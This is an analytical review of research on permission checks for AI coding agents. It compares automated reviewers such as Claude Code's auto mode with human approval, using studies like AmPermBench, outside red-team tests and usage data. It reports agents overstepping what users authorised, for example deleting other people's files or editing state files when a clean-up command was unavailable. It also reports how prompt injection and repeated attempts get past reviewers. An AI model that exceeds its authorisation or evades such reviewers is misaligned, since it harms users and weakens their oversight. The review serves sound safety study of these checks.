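The 17% is the least certain of these figures. It is about nine misses out of 52, and by a rough calculation the true rate could be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. There are more leak attempts, but the process that generated them limits their variety.

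In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code), the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the shared copy of the project. In other cases, it treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as consent. Anthropic tried changing the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

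In March, Anthropic concluded that the automated reviewer was substantially better for people who had switched off all checks, but arguably worse for people who read every request carefully.

### When the request is ambiguous

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) got a far worse result from the same reviewer in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. Their test, AmPermBench, consists of 128 requests typical of people who run software systems, such as cancelling jobs or clearing out old files. Each request makes the user's aim clear but leaves open which items it covers, how far the effects might spread or how risky the action is. A reference answer for each task determines which actions were safe.

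The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and 81.0% of the unsafe ones went ahead (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). One reason is that 93 of the 253 actions (36.8%) were edits to project files, which never reach the reviewer. When the usual command for clearing out files was unavailable, agents often edited the files that record the system's state, with much the same effect. On those clean-up tasks, 92.9% of the unsafe actions went ahead.

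The unreviewed edits account for only about 11 of the 64 percentage points between 81% and 17%. Among the 160 actions that the reviewer did examine, it missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of cases. Anthropic's 17% is the miss rate on overreach from ordinary work that a person had recognised as overreach. AmPermBench's 81% is the miss rate on requests written to omit the detail that separates a safe action from an unsafe one, and it includes actions that no reviewer saw. Ji and colleagues say that the two figures reflect different workloads and don't contradict each other. Neither is an estimate of how much harm gets through in everyday use. Anthropic's figure may be too low because it leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, and the AmPermBench figure would apply only to someone whose every request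 was ambiguous.

The gap in coverage matters in practice. In late November, Anthropic's documentation still listed edits in the project folder as exempt from automated review, apart from writes to certain protected files. Version control makes this fairly safe for source code, but it doesn't help with files that aren't in the project's history, or with edits that another program acts on before anyone looks at them.

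### Attacks by outside testers

Anthropic hired outside firms to attack the reviewer before making it a default, and published the results in August. Over two weeks, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which then strengthened the reviewer against them, mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a code repository is public and whether the project contains unsaved work. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to.

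On these unseen attacks, the reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, shared and unseen, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Some of that improvement comes from attacks Anthropic had studied. If the original miss rate on the unseen attacks was also 12%, these changes would lower it to about 8%. As Anthropic warns, the attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted, so 7% is not the miss rate for ordinary work.

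To test prompt injection, Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios in which hidden instructions directed an agent to do something irreversible, such as leaking data or committing fraud. It ran each scenario ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models working under the reviewer. However, when the company tested Claude models with every permission check switched off, attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. The models themselves resisted nearly all of the attacks, so the reviewer had almost nothing to stop.

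The results for OpenAI's Codex are more informative about automated review. With the model GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded when Codex had full access to the computer and 5.83% succeeded with Auto-review on, a drop of about 70%. Full access also removes the sandbox, so the drop can't be attributed to the reviewer alone. Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against an older Claude model, and nobody adapted them to the systems under test. The tests also left out the safeguards built into each company's own browser extension, and OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

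The software developer Simon Willison has been sceptical throughout. In March, he wrote that he was unconvinced by protections against prompt injection that rely on AI, because their answers can vary each time. He wanted a sandbox by default, with fixed limits on files and network connections. By August, he accepted that automated review was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he noted that the reviewer still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, and he asked for more independent confirmation. He was particularly worried about malicious software packages whose instructions lead the agent to install something harmful, since following a package's instructions is a normal part of programming.

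Variation in the reviewer's verdicts matters most when an attacker can try again. Suppose each attempt to leak data had an independent 5.7% chance of getting past the reviewer. The chance of at least one success would be 16% after three attempts and 69% after twenty. The real chances should be lower because similar attempts tend to get similar verdicts, but the risk from repeated attempts is why it is useful to bring in a person after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. A fixed limit on what the agent can reach has the same effect however many times the attacker tries.

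According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got past automated review after it became the default, and Anthropic told him that the software was working as designed.

### What the user has authorised

The misjudged consent in Anthropic's log and the ambiguous requests in AmPermBench reflect the same problem. A reviewer has to know what the user allowed to tell whether an agent exceeded it. The reviewer could fail because it is bad at applying permissions or because it hasn't been told what they are.

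Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, tested whether models can apply a permission they have been shown. Each of their 50 scenarios puts one action in four situations, two where it is allowed and two where it is forbidden. For instance, a refund may be allowed while an employee has delegated authority to issue it and forbidden once the employer has withdrawn that authority. A reviewer that always approves or always refuses therefore gets half of the situations wrong. Three security specialists independently labelled the 200 situations, and all three agreed on 186.

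The researchers tried eight reviewers on 160 of the situations. Two of them, a general model from the Qwen family and a safety model from OpenAI, made no mistakes. At the other extreme, a filter designed to catch harmful content approved 72 of the 80 forbidden actions, presumably because a refund without permission contains nothing offensive. A good model can therefore apply a clearly written permission, at least for a single decision. However, none of the eight was the reviewer in a commercial agent, and users seldom state their permissions so clearly.

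Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested what happens when the permission is missing. They ran three commercial agents, Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, on AmPermBench. Under the original requests, the agents' reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond what the reference answers allowed. The rates at which the reviewers blocked permitted and forbidden actions did not differ significantly, so there was no good evidence that they could tell the two apart.

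The researchers then checked where each broken rule was written down. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the rule was in neither the request nor anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of work tickets. The reference answer allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the user hadn't said so, and the agent started to delete someone else's.

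The AmPermBench miss rates are a poor measure of a reviewer's judgement, because no reviewer could have known what the vague requests were meant to allow. The danger is just as real, though, because a colleague can still lose files when a request is vague.

Yang and colleagues next added one sentence to each request, stating which environment, owner and part of the software the task covered. They then had the same reviewers assess the same recorded actions again.

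| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate, original request | 67% | 92% | 80% |
| Miss rate, scope stated | 8% | 20–26% | 20% |
| False-block rate, original request | 42% | 10% | 29% |
| False-block rate, scope stated | 2% | 3% | 2% |

Stating the scope reduced both misses and false blocks, although the drop in Codex's false blocks could be due to chance. It gave the reviewers new information, whereas Anthropic's second stage worked from the same information as the first, so the two stages could only trade one error for the other. Other changes did much less. Under the original requests, stronger models did not reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code, and showing a range of models the results of earlier steps left their pooled miss rate at about 60%.

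The sentence also improved the agents' own work. Under the original requests, 91 of the 384 tasks ended with changes outside the permitted scope. When the agents repeated all 384 with the scope stated, none of them proposed a forbidden action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. Qwen Code improved less, from 21% to 49%, partly because it kept attempting unrelated file changes that its reviewer refused.

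These are best-case results, because the researchers took the added sentences from the answer key, which made them complete and correct. A real user would have to foresee which boundaries matter, and people leave them out because they seem obvious. Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask when the scope is unclear, but they did not measure how often it would have to. Naming the items in the request might be an easier habit, and the agents almost never went beyond targets that were named directly.

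A user can write down permissions that last longer than one request once, in a file of standing project instructions that both Claude Code's reviewer and the agent read. Users and employers can also list trusted services and add their own rules, according to Anthropic's configuration guide. The default rules require specific permission for most destructive actions, but as the earlier misses show, a written rule about consent doesn't guarantee that the model will apply it. When Claude Code's reviewer judged the same 24 forbidden actions three times with unchanged requests, it approved 13, 10 and 16 of them.

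A reviewer can also detect that permission is missing and still approve the action. Codex's reviewer rates each action for user authorisation and for risk. In one run with the scope stated, it rated 30 forbidden actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, then approved 16 of them. The reasons it gave usually included that the action was small or reversible. This is defensible for a stray temporary file, but it means the reviewer treats a user's explicit limit as one consideration among several.

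### Blocks that are not decisions

A low miss rate can be misleading if the reviewer blocks actions without judging them. When Yang and colleagues used a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, for Claude Code's reviews, misses on the 24 forbidden actions fell from 10 to 1. But the model refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the slower check, and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

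Jing and colleagues found the same thing in a more controlled setting. They asked a small Qwen model to review actions in a detailed written format, and it let through none of the 80 forbidden actions and only 10 of the 80 permitted ones. But it refused only 22 of the forbidden actions. The other 58 were blocked because the software couldn't read the model's answers. When the researchers forced the answers into a readable format, the model still let through no forbidden actions, and it let through 71 of the permitted ones.

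Blocking an action when the reviewer returns no answer is still the right default. But users whose legitimate requests keep failing have a strong reason to turn the reviewer off. A test that reports only how many harmful actions the reviewer stopped can therefore make it look safest when users are most likely to turn it off.

Adding a second reviewer can catch more forbidden requests, but it has the same drawback of blocking legitimate ones. On 1,215 questions about who may access what, a larger Qwen model wrongly approved only one of 448 forbidden requests. When Jing and colleagues also required approval from OpenAI's safety model, that error disappeared, but the pair rejected 171 legitimate requests that the Qwen model alone had approved. Whether the second reviewer is worthwhile depends on how much harm the one wrong approval would have done.

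### Effects the reviewer cannot see

A reviewer that has been told exactly what the user allows can still miss a forbidden action if it can't tell what the action will affect. A command to cancel a job may contain only an identification number, while the owner's name appears in the results of an earlier search, which Claude Code withholds from its reviewer. Yang and colleagues found that models told the scope of the user's permission missed 60% of forbidden cancellations when those results were hidden and 4% when they were included. Anthropic withholds the results to defend against prompt injection, but the reviewer sometimes needs them to catch an honest mistake. Yang and colleagues did not test what happens when an attacker plants instructions in the results, so their figures don't show that including them would be safer overall.

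Some commands also do more than the user asked. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two that Claude Code's reviewer allowed because they were exactly what the user had requested. One ran a deployment tool that also overwrote a source code file. The other updated a database but also deleted three of its tables. The user presumably hadn't authorised either side effect, and neither was apparent from the commands' wording.

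The remedy tested in that work was to run the command in a sandbox first and give the reviewer a short report of what changed. In the database case, the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was enough to justify blocking the command without inspecting the program. After each block, the agent found a safe way to finish the job, in one case by backing up the database and running only the update. The typical review took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report. This kind of rehearsal suits changes to files and databases, which software can copy. Rehearsing a payment or an email to a stranger seems harder, because the effects that matter happen on someone else's computer.

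## Experiments that compare human approval with automated review

An automated reviewer's miss rate is most informative when compared with the miss rate of the person it replaces. Anthropic used this comparison as its main argument for changing Claude Code's default. Two smaller studies from 2026 compare people and software in other ways, and their results look very different.

### One dangerous command per session

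Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study, which took place in an environment built for the study rather than on the testers' own projects. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

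The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated reviewer blocked 937 of them (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused 6 that the reviewer allowed. By subtraction, both rejected 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
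| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the reviewer could stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only 0.6 percentage points more than the reviewer alone. The testers did worst on the commands where a second check would have been most useful. They refused 5.2% of the commands that the reviewer allowed, compared with 14.6% of those that it blocked. Some of the commands were probably harder for both people and the model to recognise as dangerous.

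The 89.6% assumes that the user still sees every prompt and that either the user or the reviewer can refuse a command. If the reviewer instead referred only the commands it objected to, and the user could approve them, only the 137 commands that both rejected would be stopped. That is 13.0%, slightly fewer than the testers stopped alone. The 13.0% would be too low if people took more care with a short list of suspicious commands than with a long list of mostly harmless ones.

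The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, as expected from approval fatigue. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by modelling a person whose attention runs down. In the model, a system that refers five hundred actions a day to a person can be less safe than one that refers five, because routine requests use up the attention needed to catch a dangerous one. The testers' decline is useful support because Turan's results come only from modelling.

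Fatigue explains little of the gap between the testers and the reviewer, though, because testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early on. If they had kept to that rate, they would have refused about 179 commands instead of 143. The size of the decline is also uncertain, because Anthropic does not report how many testers saw more than 50 prompts or whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, part of the decline would reflect who they were rather than fatigue.

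### How far to trust the 89%

Anthropic commissioned the largest study of this question and had an interest in the answer, since it sells Claude Code and published the result to justify a change to the product. An outside vendor recorded the decisions, which helps, but the announcement describes the method only briefly. Anthropic calls the participants professional testers in the text and paid developers in a chart, so it is unclear how much programming they did for a living.

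The announcement also does not list the dangerous commands or give the number of different ones. If the 1,053 prompts used a few dozen commands, the 89% is based on the reviewer's verdicts on only those commands, no matter how many people saw them.

The study measured misses but not false blocks, so a tester who refused every prompt would have scored 100%. Anthropic's low false-block rate for the reviewer comes from a separate test on its own staff's work, and Anthropic published no such rate for the testers. Without one, it is unclear how much of the 13.6% comes from testers recognising danger and how much from testers occasionally refusing prompts for other reasons.

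The test probably also favored the automated reviewer, which looks for actions that don't match the user's request. A dangerous command inserted into someone else's session is unlikely to have much to do with that request. Real overreach tends to stay closer to it, and the same reviewer missed 17% of the cases from Anthropic's own log and far more when requests were ambiguous. People might also do worse on subtler cases, so these misses don't show that the gap between human and automated review would close.

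None of these weaknesses seems large enough to reverse a difference of 75 points. Chance is unlikely to explain it either, since the testers' true rate is probably between about 12% and 16%. The study is strong evidence for the limited claim that the reviewer is much better at stopping blatantly dangerous commands than people working through a stream of prompts. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice is compatible with the result, because a user examining one important change is in a different position from a tester at the fiftieth prompt.

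### When the reviewer hands the decision back

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of giving an agent permission. Yan preregistered the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the main data, and had no funding from an employer or institution. The 113 participants were Americans who did not work in software, the kind of people who use an agent more for email and errands than for code.

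Each participant supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of sorting an inbox, getting to the airport and wrapping up a trip. The whole study took people about 11 minutes on average, including the questions before and after the simulated day. Of the assistant's 18 actions, the day's tasks required 11, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other 7 were overreach:

- calling the airport to confirm the flight
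- adding $12 travel insurance
- permanently deleting an old work timesheet
- reading recent bank transactions
- posting publicly that the user was travelling
- buying a $25 lounge pass
- reading private messages

One group approved or denied all 18 actions. A second group had an automated reviewer, a Claude model that had judged each action before the study began. The reviewer could let an action go ahead or refer it to the user, but could not block it. A third group wrote standing rules before the day started, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. Every prompt described the action in everyday words, with the amount, recipient or data involved.

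| | Approve every action | Automated review | Users' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

The automated reviewer referred 10 actions to the user, including all 7 that overreached by going beyond the tasks, and let the other 8 go ahead. People then approved the overreach in 142 of 308 cases (46.1%), so the combination stopped only 53.9%. A reviewer with the power to block would have stopped all the overreach, but also three actions the user needed, including the ride to the airport.

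This result bears on whether people judge better when software gives them a short list of suspicious actions. Yan told the participants with a reviewer that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure about. Of their 10 prompts, 7 concerned overreach, compared with 7 of 18 for people who had to approve every action. They also spent longer on each prompt, about 12 seconds instead of 8. Even so, they refused slightly less overreach, although a gap of about six points between groups this small could easily be due to chance.

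The experiment therefore does not support the idea that a shorter list makes people more discerning. But overreach was common in both lists, so the experiment did not test whether people do better when a reviewer filters the list so that a rare danger becomes common in it.

Approving an overreach action is also not always a mistake. Yan classified an action as overreach if the day's tasks did not call for it, whatever the participant thought of it. Of the people who approved every action themselves, 88% allowed the call to the airport, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, this group approved 32% of overreach actions, and participants with a reviewer approved 40%. Some of these people may have liked the idea of insurance.

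Other approvals seem to have been less considered. Before the simulated day began, participants answered questions about whether an assistant should do similar things unasked. People who later wrote rules saw 56 overreach prompts for something they had personally said an assistant should never do, and they approved 24 of them. They may have changed their minds once they saw the particular case, and approving had no real consequences in a simulation, but their approvals are hard to treat as a reliable record of what people want.

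### Rules that mostly said "ask"

Yan's participants mostly declined to settle these decisions in advance, even though standing rules ought to spare people most of them. Of the 140 rules they wrote, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories.

An "ask" rule is a confirmation prompt set up ahead of time. Participants with rules faced 245 overreach actions. The "never" rules blocked 31, the "allow" rules let 15 through, and the "ask" rules sent the other 199 to the user, who approved 133 of them (66.8%). About nine in ten of the overreach actions that went ahead did so because a user approved them when asked.

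The 66.8% approval rate was higher than in the other two groups, both overall and for each of the seven actions. Some of the difference comes from selection, because people who wrote "never" for an action did not see prompts for it, and they may have been the most cautious. Selection does not seem to explain all of it. If every automatic block counted as a refusal, the approval rate would still be 58%, compared with 40% for people who were asked to approve every action and 46% for people with a reviewer.

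Yan could not establish why people with rules approved more. They may have felt that writing the rules had already dealt with the danger, as some employees in the 15-month phishing trial felt protected by a training page, though this is a guess. Participants in all three groups reported a similar sense of control, although those with rules were the least protected, so feeling in control is evidently a poor measure of how safe a permission system is.

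After adjustment, rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap between rules and automated review is less certain, because it was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan also recruited some of the rules group later, without random assignment. The original random sample gave a similar result, with rules blocking 25 points less overreach than approval of every action, but it had only 16 people in the rules group.

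"Never" was sometimes clearly the better choice. Both actions that touched private information were overreach, so a "never" rule would have stopped them without blocking anything the tasks required, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose one. However, participants could not know in advance which actions would come up, and the other categories were harder. A single rule for spending money had to cover both the ride and the lounge pass. The "never" rules that participants wrote also blocked 11 actions that the tasks required.

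Yan suggests two ideas that the experiment did not test. The first is narrower rules based on a user's answers. For example, after the user approves several messages to the same colleague, the software could offer to allow messages to that colleague and keep asking about anyone new. The second is a short countdown with a cancel button for actions that the user can reverse.

A real product would also have to match each of an agent's tools to the rule that applies. Yan built a model-based system for this and tested it on tool descriptions labelled by hand by three people. With a simulated "never" rule for each kind of action, the system failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rule should have covered and stopped 4% that it should not have. The experiment on people used matches that Yan had checked beforehand, so these errors would add to those in the table.

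### Why people stopped 13.6% in one study and 59.6% in the other

People who had to approve every action stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's study and 59.6% of overreach in Yan's. The two groups faced different tasks, so the figures can both be right.

| | Coding study | Simulated day |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful or unwanted requests | One per session | 7 of 18 |
| Length | More than 50 prompts for some people | 18 prompts |
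| What the prompt showed | A command | A sentence in everyday words |
| Participant's job | Coding work | Judging the requests |
| Typical case | A clearly dangerous command | An unrequested purchase or intrusion |
| Share stopped | 13.6% | 59.6% |

The rarity of attacks probably matters most. Someone who has just turned down a lounge pass and a public post has reason to scrutinize the next request, while Anthropic's testers had one chance to catch an attack, after a run of harmless prompts. But making targets rare in Wolfe's visual search experiment raised the miss rate only to 30%, and the testers missed 86%. The testers also had code to work on, while Wolfe's participants only had to search.

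Session length explains much less, since testers who met the dangerous command early still refused only about 17%.

The wording of the prompts may have widened the gap. Anyone can judge "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass", but commands are harder to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a command to run a setup script looks routine even though approving it permits whatever the script contains. It found prompts that did not tell the user enough in 31 of 290 reports of agents damaging files. Most products that ask for approval while the agent works ask about a single command or call, according to Wang and colleagues, so Anthropic's prompts were closer to what people see today. But Anthropic describes its commands as clearly dangerous, and professional testers should have understood many of them. Plain wording may help because people take in a short sentence at a glance,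 even when they are not really reading.

Nothing real was at stake in either study. Testers who approved a destructive command in a disposable environment lost nothing, and may have assumed, correctly, that the organisers had made it safe. Yan's participants also risked nothing, but they had to imagine that the money and messages were theirs, and Yan had told them that their job was to make decisions. Developers might take more care with their own systems, as people did with their own passwords in the research on browser warnings, though neither study tested this.

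Developers may not review an agent's actions more closely when the stakes are higher. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers, 65 of whom worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven types of action in the survey, these 65 reported approving actions without close review more often than the other developers did. The results are self-reported, and developers of critical systems may count on later tests to catch mistakes.

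The 13.6% figure is the better guide to a long coding session with an agent that asks about commands, while the 59.6% figure is closer to what people do when requests are few, readable and often unwelcome. Neither is a general measure of human vigilance. For example, someone whose agent handles email and shopping would see readable requests that are rarely dangerous, a combination that neither study tested.

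In both studies, the reviewer flagged most or all of the harmful actions, and people approved a large share of the actions it flagged. Yan observed directly what happens when a person has the last word. In Anthropic's study, the testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the reviewer blocked, though they did not know its verdict.

### Prompts that show more

A designer can change what a prompt shows more easily than any of the other differences between the two studies. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much changing this helps, using requests whose harm is hard to see from the request alone.

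In one example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only" from some invoices. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file has an ordinary name. The request is harmful only because the agent put raw data in the file several steps earlier.

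Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four kinds of prompt. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, for a total of 960 decisions. The first prompt gave a short description of the action. The second added its exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third added the user's original instruction and a chronological log of every earlier step. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but quoted the instruction at the top and stated the combined effect just above the buttons, for example that the file came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Participants had to decide for themselves whether that broke the instruction.

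| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, instruction and full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the effect | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

Unsafe approvals fell from 66 of 120 with the first prompt to 29 of 120 with the last, a drop of 30.8 percentage points that is unlikely to be chance. About 22 points of the drop came from giving people more facts and about 8 from arranging the facts better, though the benefit of the arrangement is uncertain. After adjustment, the organised prompt reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

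People also refused more harmless requests as the prompts grew more informative, so some of the improvement was general caution. But refusals of harmful requests rose by 37 out of 120 and refusals of harmless ones by 7, so people got better at telling them apart. Google saw no sign of such an improvement when it redesigned Chrome's certificate warning. That warning had to describe a danger in general terms, while Hossain and colleagues' prompts contained the evidence about the particular case.

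The better prompts took about twice as long to answer. At the median times, answering 50 prompts a day would take about 14 minutes with the short description and 28 minutes with the organised prompt. Volunteers had reason to spend that time in a 20-minute session where half the requests were harmful. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main problem when harmful requests are rare, and they want future studies to vary how common such requests are.

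The clearer display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested made people more confident but not meaningfully more accurate. Hossain and colleagues' participants were slightly more accurate with the organised prompt than with the log, and their confidence matched their accuracy slightly better. These results don't necessarily conflict, since both studies were small and the first tested finished answers rather than requests to act. In the hardest cases, where the harm passed through several intermediate files, people approved 7 of 30 requests whether they saw the organised prompt or the log.

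The study has other weaknesses. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister it and do not say whether they assigned the volunteers to prompts at random. They also showed people only correct statements of the effect. A confident but wrong statement could lead a user to approve something harmful, and Hossain and colleagues recommend testing how often people would notice the error.

### A gate that does not ask

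The statements in the organised prompt depend on a monitor, a program that records what the agent does and tracks which files derive from which data. Before a consequential action, the monitor compares the likely effect with the user's restriction and classifies the action as allowed, a violation or unknown. Hossain and colleagues also used the monitor without human review, to block both violations and unknowns.

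The experiment tested the gate on two small open-weight models in simulated tasks, with 120 malicious runs for each. The baseline approved every request, like a user who never reads the prompts. With one model, the gate reduced the share of runs in which harm occurred from 43.3% (52 runs) to 5.0% (6 runs). With the other, the share fell from 48.3% to 5.8%. However, the agents completed 4 fewer of the 120 harmless runs for each model with the gate on.

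In a separate test on 120 harmful and 120 harmless requests, the gate would have let through 7 harmful requests and stopped 7 harmless ones, or 5.8% of each. People with the best prompt approved 24.2% of harmful requests and refused 14.2% of harmless ones. The gate made fewer errors of both kinds, but the comparison is rough because the two sets of requests were different.

The gate received an explicit statement of the user's restriction and a complete record of the agent's steps, which a real gate might lack. When Hossain and colleagues removed the comparison with the user's restriction, the monitor caught 37.5% of violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86.2%, and its false alerts tripled. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that reviewers fail mostly when nobody has told them what the user allows. When part of the record was missing, the agent completed only 76.7%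 of harmless tasks, because the gate blocked whatever it could not classify. Attacks designed to evade the monitor also lowered the share of violations depending on earlier steps that it caught, to 75.0%.

Hossain and colleagues suggest that the gate should decide the clear cases and pass unknown ones to the user, with an explanation of what evidence is missing. That would allow some of the legitimate work that the gate now blocks. But it would also rely on people to judge the uncertain cases, and Yan's participants approved nearly half of the overreach that a reviewer referred to them.

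## Approval records, interviews and incident reports from agents in use

Records from real use avoid the artificial stakes of an experiment, but people are not randomly assigned to their settings, and whoever publishes the records chooses what to count. The largest set comes from Anthropic, which reported in August 2026 how people respond to permission prompts in Claude Code.

### What a 97% approval rate means

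Users approved 97% of the prompts, which Anthropic took as a sign that many of them click by reflex. That may be true, but the approval rate alone is not enough to show it. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, someone who judges every request perfectly approves 99.9% of them and someone who reads nothing approves 100%, both higher than the real users' rate. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which does not get tired, approved 99% of the requests in the company's illustrative set.

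On the same assumption, users refused about 30 requests in every 1,000 when only one was dangerous. Most refusals must therefore have had other causes, such as a dislike of the agent's approach. Anthropic would need separate approval rates for harmful and harmless requests to tell careful users from careless ones, but nobody has labelled ordinary requests as harmful or harmless. The controlled study avoided this problem by planting a dangerous command, which most testers approved.

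Users were much more likely to reject a plan for a whole task, turning down 39% of those Claude presented, so they evidently don't agree to everything they are shown. But a plan arrives before any work has been done, so little is lost by rejecting it, and it concerns what the user wants, which the user knows best. Rejected plans are usually not dangerous. The higher rejection rate is a reason to ask people about goals rather than commands, but it doesn't mean that they would refuse many more commands if they read them.

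### Switching the prompts off

As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets Claude Code run certain commands without asking, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow a programming language such as Python to run, which gives the agent nearly as much freedom. It is unclear whether those are shares of all active users, in which case about 48% had given the agent almost unlimited permission, or only of users with rules, in which case about 24% had.

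About 62% of users had at some point either turned off the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a command. Turning off the checks is drastic, but clicking "don't ask again" for one harmless test command gives up very little protection. The more telling figure is that 25% of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission prompts. Some of those sessions may have run in a disposable environment where the agent could do no lasting damage, but Anthropic does not report how many.

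Turning checks off and setting standing rules also affect the 97% approval rate. Sessions with checks off produce no prompts, so the figure partly leaves out the people least willing to answer them. Standing rules remove routine requests, which should leave users with a riskier mix to judge. Both effects would tend to lower the approval rate, so 97% is slightly more worrying than it first appears.

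Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because its engineers were bypassing the checks. About 10% of its sessions since mid-May included a blocked action. Anthropic presents this as evidence that auto mode's reviewer is useful, but false alarms alone could explain it. Anthropic measured a 0.4% false-block rate on its own staff's work, and at that rate a session with 26 reviewed actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false block.

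### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the harm done under manual approval and auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for severity and, separately, for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0 for severity, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

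Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so neither is the rate of serious harm in ordinary use. The comparison is fair only if the safety systems flag manual and automatic sessions in the same way. Suppose each mode produced 63 seriously harmful sessions. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automatic ones, the percentages would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Anthropic does not give the number of sessions in either group.

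The users differed too. Auto mode was not yet the default, so its users or their employers had chosen it. Garner Health, for example, set it for all 550 of its employees. A company that manages its settings centrally may also keep better backups and give its agents narrower access. Individuals who chose auto mode may have been more experienced, or they may have wanted to leave the agent alone with longer and riskier jobs, which would make auto mode look worse than it is. The manual group may also include actions that a standing rule allowed without anyone reviewing them.

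The grading could also miss some unrequested actions. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the reviewer typically erred by reading consent into a vague request. A grading model with the same weakness would class such an action as requested and leave it out of the 2.4%. It would make the same mistake about manual sessions, but there its errors would be less likely to coincide with the approver's.

The result points the same way as the controlled study, and because the gap persists at every severity level, it is unlikely to result from the choice of one threshold. But it is much weaker evidence than that study. Anthropic could have learned more by first making auto mode the default for a random half of its users.

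### What practitioners say they do

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Respondents could choose several answers.

| Statement about permission requests | Share of 107 respondents |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
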